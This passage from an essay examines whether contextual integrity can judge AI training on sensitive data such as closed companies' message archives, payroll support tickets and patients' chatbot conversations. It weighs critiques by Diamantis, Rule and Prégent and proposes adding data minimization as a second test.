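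Companies that close can sell their records as well. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, which quotes a Forbes report, describes the sale of a 13-year archive of Slack messages, Jira tickets and emails from a company called cielo24. SimpleClosure, which helps companies shut down, is launching a marketplace for such archives and for code. Its chief executive, Dori Yona, describes "a feeling of a gold rush" among AI companies.

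A company that has closed has little reason to keep its records secret, but the people in its messages may still want them kept private. They wrote to colleagues about deadlines, illnesses and each other, and many had probably left before anyone considered selling the messages. SimpleClosure removes personally identifiable information before a sale. This helps, but a language model could still identify people from the many clues in several years of messages.

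Archivists have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. In *Of Provenance and Privacy*, Bingo applies contextual integrity to people who appear in archived records, and suggests that archivists use a record's origins and past use to decide how it should circulate, instead of simply whether to open or close it. By that approach, a company that has shut down could sell its code after removing any personal data, if no contract forbids the sale. It might let historians read the messages under supervision, but selling them to an AI developer is much harder to justify, and the company should at least ask the former employees first.

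### A supplier trains on support tickets

The patient's employer uses payroll software that keeps rejecting the patient's sick leave. A personnel manager opens a support ticket with the supplier, explains that the leave is for epilepsy, and attaches a screenshot showing the patient's name and salary and the company's bonus formula. The supplier's technicians need some of this to fix the fault. Later, the supplier uses its customers' tickets to train a model that answers questions about the software.

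An evaluator has to consider two contexts because the ticket belongs to a business service but the diagnosis came from the patient's employment. Consent is also likely to come from the wrong person, since the personnel manager or an administrator would accept the supplier's terms and the patient might never know the ticket existed.

Training AI on company data can be compared to how support technicians learn. They have always used what they learn from one customer's problem to solve the next customer's. They may share the solution, but not the first customer's bonus formula or the name of an employee who was ill.

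| | A model for that customer alone | A model shared among customers | A model open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might learn something from the ticket | The employer's own staff | Staff at other companies, including competitors | Anyone |
| Risk to the employer | Small | A competitor learns the bonus formula | The formula becomes public |
| Risk to the patient | Colleagues learn the diagnosis | A future employer learns it | Anyone could learn it |
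| Training by default? | Yes, if the contract allows it | Only on solutions and details common to many customers | No |

If the supplier trains a separate model that only the employer's staff can use, the employer's permission is normally enough, because the information returns to the company that sent it and serves nearly the same purpose. OpenAI similarly promises its business customers that only they can use their custom models. The danger is that some staff could learn things from the model that they shouldn't know. The personnel manager may know about an employee's epilepsy, for example, but the sales team should not. The supplier should therefore limit the model to personnel staff or remove names and diagnoses before training.

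Atlassian's new terms allow it to use customers' tickets in Jira Service Management to improve its products for all customers. Atlassian removes names and email addresses and combines data from many customers. When it extracts common phrases, it keeps those that appear often across customers, such as "vacation policy", and drops rare ones that may be unique to one organization. This is a sensible safeguard, because a phrase that hundreds of companies use isn't secret. Removing names alone would be weaker, because a ticket about "the night manager who is off with epilepsy" could still identify the manager.

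The payroll supplier could justify a shared model if employers agreed and the supplier kept only what recurs across many customers. It could enforce the second condition more strictly by applying differential privacy to each customer's data as a whole rather than to each ticket. The supplier wouldn't need each employee's consent, because the model would learn how to fix a sick-leave fault and almost nothing about whose leave it was. If an employer later withdrew, the supplier should follow Atlassian, which promises to delete the contributed data and retrain any models that used it. Such retraining is probably more practical for a supplier's specialized models than for a general-purpose chatbot.

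**A model open to the public.** Now the supplier adds the tickets to the training data for a chatbot that anyone can use. OpenAI may similarly use its own support conversations to improve its models if the user has training turned on. Most of the benefit goes to members of the public, who have no role in the payroll service. The employer can agree to reveal its bonus formula, but not the patient's diagnosis. Models trained further on a small, sensitive collection are also the most likely to repeat it. The supplier shouldn't train a public model on raw tickets, even with every employer's permission.

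Support teams often turn recurring problems into help articles, which explain the solution without mentioning the customer. The supplier could help the public better by having its staff write and check such articles, publishing them, and training the public model on them instead.

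## Whether the framework can give a verdict on a new technology

The verdicts on the payroll supplier and the patient's chatbot conversation both relied on comparisons with older practices. Several critics of contextual integrity think such comparisons let an evaluator reach almost any conclusion. Others object that the theory protects norms that don't deserve protection, or that an information flow can be appropriate under the theory and still be wrong.

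### Two careful evaluators, two verdicts

In *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, Rule (2019) argues that most social norms are volatile and contested, especially in areas that change as fast as privacy. People can interpret the norms of any setting in several ways and tend to choose the interpretation that fits their existing values. Rule thinks this flexibility helps explain why the theory appeals to policymakers who want to calm disputes between companies and privacy advocates.

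In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis imagines a neutral judge who sincerely tries to apply the theory. The judge must first decide what the context is. Nissenbaum compares people who use Google to researchers in a library, but Google could call them its customers, or the product it offers advertisers. Advertisers and the owners of the websites in the results would probably describe the context differently. Each description is partly accurate, and the theory gives no party the authority to choose among them. Nissenbaum herself predicted in 2015 that rival interests would compete to define "context".

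The judge must then weigh values, including autonomy, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth. Each has several meanings, and Diamantis finds no ranking among them. Nissenbaum hopes that the purposes of the context will settle such conflicts, but people disagree about purposes too. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, takes American health care as an example. Nissenbaum says its values include relieving suffering and curing illness, but someone who looked at how the market-based system works could argue that its dominant values are efficient diagnosis and getting drugs to market quickly.

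Two judges could both follow the framework's procedure and still disagree about whether a company may train on the patient's chatbot conversation. One might treat the chatbot as a confidant and forbid the training, worried that patients will hide symptoms, while the other might treat it as a search engine and permit the training for the sake of better answers for future patients.

Diamantis concludes that contextual integrity may recognize no clear-cut violations. Under a consent theory, by contrast, a company that never discloses a practice has clearly done wrong. Diamantis's conclusion goes too far. Suppose a clinic published the medical model that Ronaghi and colleagues built, and anyone with an appointment reminder could use it to extract a patient's notes. It is hard to think of any description of the context or ranking of values that would make this appropriate.

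An evaluator can find out how much the ambiguity matters by repeating the assessment under each plausible description. For the chatbot conversation, two of the three comparisons count against training by default and the third may permit it, so the verdict is open to reasonable dispute, unlike the verdict on the published medical model.

Disagreement about privacy can also be useful. CCSP's *new article on privacy ethics* (2017), a notice about work by Colin Koopman and collaborators, describes their view that debate can produce ideas suited to different situations. This helps a legislature, which can keep debating, more than a judge, who must decide a case.

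### Why courts might come to favor companies

Diamantis predicts that if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal rule, neutral judges would gradually shrink the protection of privacy. If the patient sued the chatbot company, the company would have several advantages:

- It could afford the lawyers and technical experts that a complicated, open-ended test rewards.
- It could take the same position in every court, while the people suing it would want different things.
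- It designed the chatbot, so it influenced how users and judges see the context before anyone sued.
- Its privacy policy might be the only written evidence of what both sides expected.

A judge's mistake would also be harder to correct if it permitted the training than if it forbade it. A company that is wrongly refused can change a detail, such as removing users' names, and try again. But if the training is wrongly permitted, other companies can copy the practice, people will come to expect it, and a later judge may then find a norm that allows it. Patients can't easily force courts to reconsider, and since the theory treats each context separately, a victory over a chatbot company would do little for an employee whose diagnosis was in a payroll ticket. Training makes mistakes even harder to reverse, because developers can't reliably remove one person's data from a finished model.

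This prediction concerns a legal rule that doesn't exist. The Cologne ruling on Meta supports it a little, because the European balancing test also considers the setting in which people shared their data, and the court sided with the company. But that was one provisional decision under a different test. Companies would also keep many of their advantages under a consent test, since they write the terms that people accept. Diamantis concedes that the rival theories may be worse.

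The argument is therefore stronger against having judges apply the theory as an open-ended test than against the theory itself. Legislators could use the theory to write specific rules like those in HIPAA. Prégent notes that the US Federal Trade Commission followed the theory's method in a 2012 report with recommendations for businesses and policymakers.

Diamantis suggests three changes: describing the context from the viewpoint of one party, such as the person whose data it is; ranking the values; and banning some practices outright, such as face recognition in public places. Diamantis doubts that the result would still count as contextual integrity. The first change seems compatible with the framework, at least where a company has encouraged people to see the context in a certain way.

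### Web search and the public library

Search companies keep records of what people look for. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum judged this practice by comparing it to the library, where librarians keep borrowing records in strict confidence. She concluded that search companies should treat queries in a similar way. Prégent objects that the comparison is invalid:

1. Contextual integrity defers to an entrenched norm because the norm developed within a particular context and suits its purposes.
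2. Librarians' norms developed in libraries, and web search is a different context.
3. Librarians' norms therefore have no special authority over web search.

Prégent adds that an evaluator who is allowed to borrow norms can choose convenient ones. Newspapers, television news and the Yellow Pages also store information for the public, with open access as their norm. An evaluator who started from that norm might find nothing unusual in a search company's tracking. Even libraries have competing norms. After the September 11 attacks, the Patriot Act allowed librarians to pass borrowing records to the government, and an evaluator who put security first could choose that rule.

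Diamantis argues that comparing Google to a library can work against the people the comparison was meant to protect. The public library in Iowa City asked Diamantis for a driver's license before issuing a card, and showing a false one would have been a felony. If Google is like a library, it could argue that it may demand identification before anyone searches, and that anonymous users violate its privacy.

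This objection matters most for the chatbot conversation. The forum post and the sleep recording came from contexts that already had norms, so an evaluator can start from those. Prégent accepts evaluations of this kind, such as judging a doctor's AI assistant by the existing norms of health care. But the verdict on the chatbot conversation relied on norms borrowed from confidants, search engines and word processors.

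The best reply is that a comparison can supply reasons even if it can't transfer a norm's authority. Librarians keep borrowing records confidential so that people can explore ideas freely. If people would also avoid some searches for fear of exposure, the same reason applies to a search company. Libraries demand identification because they need to know who has their books, and that reason doesn't apply to a search company, which lends nothing. The norm of open access in newspapers concerns what they publish, and doesn't settle what a publisher may do with a record of who read which article.

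Nissenbaum also made a weaker claim about the comparison than Prégent suggests. Prégent quotes her as calling the library a "complete comparison point", but Diamantis's longer quotation shows that she called it "a plausible if not complete comparison point".

A drawback of this reply is that finding a similar practice no longer gives a quick verdict. If the reasons behind a norm are what count, the verdict depends mostly on the moral assessment. Nissenbaum accepted something close to this in 2019, after audiences kept raising practices that had no obvious precedent. She wrote that an evaluator can describe the flow and then consider interests, values and purposes, without first finding an earlier practice. Skipping the comparison also reduces the risk Prégent identifies, that a badly chosen one leads the evaluator to skip the moral assessment.

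### Judging only in hindsight

Prégent argues that the moral assessment also fails when a technology is "socially disruptive", meaning that it severely changes a context's norms and values. Prégent's examples include civil aviation, the contraceptive pill and the public launch of the web. When such a technology arrives, the old norms no longer fit, new ones have yet to form, and people are unsure which values matter most. An evaluator then has no stable norms or values to judge the technology by, and can apply contextual integrity only in retrospect.

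Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, is more pessimistic about disruption in general. People need to agree on some basic judgments before they can make progress on a moral question together, and he thinks disruption breaks down this agreement. In his example, the refrigerator made ice deliveries unnecessary, but everyone still knew what keeping food fresh meant, whereas the mechanical ventilator put doctors in situations where it was unclear what their duty of care required. Lane doubts that anyone can "get ahead" of such disruption.

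Training is like the refrigerator in some respects and the ventilator in others. If a model repeats a patient's diagnosis to strangers, the developer has clearly broken a confidence. It is less clear whether the developer has broken one by training on a message that the model never repeats, and two people who agree completely about doctors' duties could disagree about it.

But training hasn't disrupted everything. Sick people still want to get better, and they still need to speak frankly to get good advice. An evaluator can ask whether training on their conversations makes this harder, even before there is a norm about training. Prégent also admits to having no clear threshold for how disruptive a technology must be before the theory can't judge it. A developer could exploit this by calling its practice unprecedented whenever the existing norms are inconvenient.

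If a verdict took ten years, developers would go on training until then, and patients couldn't take back what they had disclosed. It seems better to reach a provisional verdict now, attach conditions to it and review it as evidence arrives.

Nissenbaum argues that where nobody can find an entrenched norm, the theory "fares no worse than other accounts of privacy" in which social norms play a role. This defense is narrow, because people can apply consent and differential privacy before norms form, as when a patient refuses consent or a developer calculates ε.

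But these tests don't avoid the problem entirely. Nissenbaum argues that people who define privacy as secrecy or control still have to explain which flows deserve protection, which requires considering what the information means to people. A consent test still needs exceptions, and someone has to choose ε and the protected unit for differential privacy. Both tests can give an answer sooner than contextual integrity, but they postpone some of the hardest questions.

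### Norms that don't deserve protection

O'Neill (2022), in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, extends the theory beyond privacy to the effects of technology in general. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, summarizes the procedure. An evaluator first checks whether a technology is likely to disrupt an entrenched norm. If so, the evaluator considers whether the norm helps people achieve ends they share. The violation is genuine only if the norm does help, and the evaluator must still decide whether a genuine violation is a problem.

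O'Neill defends caution about changing existing norms with the principle of Chesterton's fence. If we don't understand why a norm exists, we should hesitate to remove it, because it may serve a purpose we haven't noticed.

Van de Poel has some sympathy for this caution but points out that a norm can also last because it suits the powerful. In some cases, norms changing too slowly is the greater danger. Many of today's norms developed before environmental damage was a major concern, so coal plants could contribute to climate change without disrupting any of them. A technology can also reinforce an injustice without violating an entrenched norm, in which case the procedure would never flag it.

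Suppose the patient's employer trains a model on old staff appraisals to recommend promotions. Managers have always used appraisals for this, and only they see the model's recommendations. But earlier managers gave lower marks to people who took sick leave, and the model learns to mark them down too. The subjects, senders, recipients and information type are unchanged, and so is the purpose. If the evaluator finds that the flow conforms to the entrenched norm, the analysis ends, even though the model may spread the old prejudice to every department.

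Nissenbaum can reply that only legitimate norms count. Her fourth tenet allows an evaluator to judge the norm itself, and a norm that punishes people for illness would be unfair. But in the usual procedure, the evaluator makes this moral assessment only when a practice departs from a norm or when no norm exists. The evaluator would therefore need another reason to examine the appraisals, such as a complaint from the patient.

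Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) observe in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that studies of how people use computers rarely use the full framework to evaluate flows. Checking only whether a flow conforms to existing norms can't reveal an injustice that everyone is used to. An evaluator who wants to catch unjust norms should therefore carry out the moral assessment even when a flow conforms, at least for systems that affect many people, although this would take longer.

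### When a practice becomes normal

A company can also change the norm. Suppose a chatbot company first trains only on conversations that users have rated. It then adds the conversations of people who opt in, later those of everyone who hasn't opted out, and finally the files they attach. Each step goes only slightly beyond the last. After some years, most users expect all of it, and an evaluator who surveys them finds a norm that permits training.

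Diamantis thinks companies could deliberately change their practices gradually, because gradual changes provoke few complaints and the theory then treats the result as the new standard. According to the article, Nissenbaum wrote in 2010 that the theory "appears to provide no buffer" against such shifts. She hoped that the strength of social contexts and their norms would prevent them. That seems doubtful where a few companies can change the default settings for hundreds of millions of people.

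One remedy is to judge each use by the norms that applied when the person shared the information. If the patient posted about epilepsy in 2015, it shouldn't matter that people had grown used to AI training by 2025. But this doesn't protect posts that people write after the norm has changed.

For new posts and conversations, an evaluator has to rely on the moral assessment, which doesn't depend on how familiar a practice is. If patients leave out symptoms because a company trains on their conversations, their care suffers even if they have come to regard the training as normal. Keeping today's norms unchanged would be a mistake, since some changes are improvements.

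A norm can also suit most people but fail a minority. Diamantis quotes a 2020 paper, *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, in which Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte argued that the concerns of vulnerable people "can slip through" an analysis based on norms. They also warned that such people have no say in what others agree is appropriate, and that the powerful can make privacy violations seem normal.

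Memorization strengthens this objection because an average rating would hide differences in what people risk. Models are more likely to memorize rare sequences, so a patient with an unusual illness may face a greater risk than the healthy majority whose answers dominate a survey. People with a stigmatized condition also have more to lose if a model reveals it.

Evaluators can take this into account in the moral assessment, because it covers who is harmed and who gains power. But they need to know that the affected group exists. Researchers could report the views of people with stigmatized illnesses separately, and a citizen panel on medical training data should include some of them.

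### Wrongs that aren't about privacy, and losses that are justified

A flow can respect privacy and still be wrong. The Instagram users who objected to getting no credit for their creative work had a complaint of this kind. The employer's promotion model is also unfair, whether or not it affects anyone's privacy. If an evaluator included every such objection in the moral assessment, "privacy" would mean little more than "ethics". Diamantis quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Lisa Austin, who argues that some misuses of information are better described as harassment or defamation.

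The framework's verdict is best read as a verdict on privacy alone. If training is appropriate under contextual integrity, the developer has answered the privacy objection but may still owe people payment, credit or fair treatment.

Sophia Wushanley raised a different problem at the 2026 symposium, according to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider. She described a doctor who must decide whether to report a patient's disease to the health authorities or to people who may have caught it. Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy in an appropriate report. Wushanley instead suggested accepting that privacy often restricts the flow of information, and that other values, such as public health, can justify losing some privacy.

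Members of the symposium audience pointed out that stopping a flow isn't the same as protecting privacy, since secrecy can be good or bad. Even so, Wushanley's description fits some cases better. For example, a patient whose doctor reports their disease may agree that the report was right and still feel exposed.

The two views can lead to the same verdict on training but encourage different attitudes afterward. Suppose researchers may properly train a diagnostic model on recordings from a sleep clinic. If the patients have lost some privacy, the researchers have a continuing reason to reduce that loss, for instance by switching to a more private training method when one becomes accurate enough. That reason is easier to overlook if the flow is appropriate and the patients have lost no privacy. Nissenbaum could add a duty to use the least intrusive method to the transmission principle, but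 someone would have to think of adding it.

### Adding data minimization

Data minimization provides such a duty. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Unveils Paper on State Data Minimization Trends* (2025) explains that, broadly, this principle forbids organizations from collecting, using or keeping more personal data than they need for an identified, lawful purpose. It is part of the GDPR and has long been a principle of data protection.

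At the 2026 symposium, Apthorpe proposed that evaluators use data minimization and contextual integrity together. Apthorpe warned that context gaming undermines contextual integrity and that self-serving purposes undermine data minimization. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that Apthorpe argued these weaknesses mostly don't overlap, so each test can catch problems that the other misses. The presentation showed how the verdicts can differ through two examples, Discord's age checks and Meta's use of AI to personalize advertising.

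For example, a clinic might train a model to spot dangerous drug combinations using its patients' complete records. The clinic's staff may already see these records, so the flow could conform to the norms of health care. But data minimization would exclude home addresses and notes about a patient's marriage, because the model doesn't need them. Conversely, a company that builds a medical chatbot may need detailed accounts of illness. If it takes them from conversations that patients held in confidence, it satisfies data minimization but violates the norms under which the patients shared them.

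Combining the two tests is less effective for a general-purpose model, because it lacks a specific purpose and a definite context, which weakens both tests.

An evaluator can still apply data minimization by asking the developer for evidence that it needs the patients' conversations. The developer could train two smaller models, one on patients' conversations and one on similar conversations from paid volunteers, and compare their medical advice. If the advice were equally good, the developer would have little reason to use the patients' conversations. If the model trained on volunteers' conversations gave worse advice, the developer would have shown a need for the patients' conversations, but would still have to justify breaking the patients' confidence.
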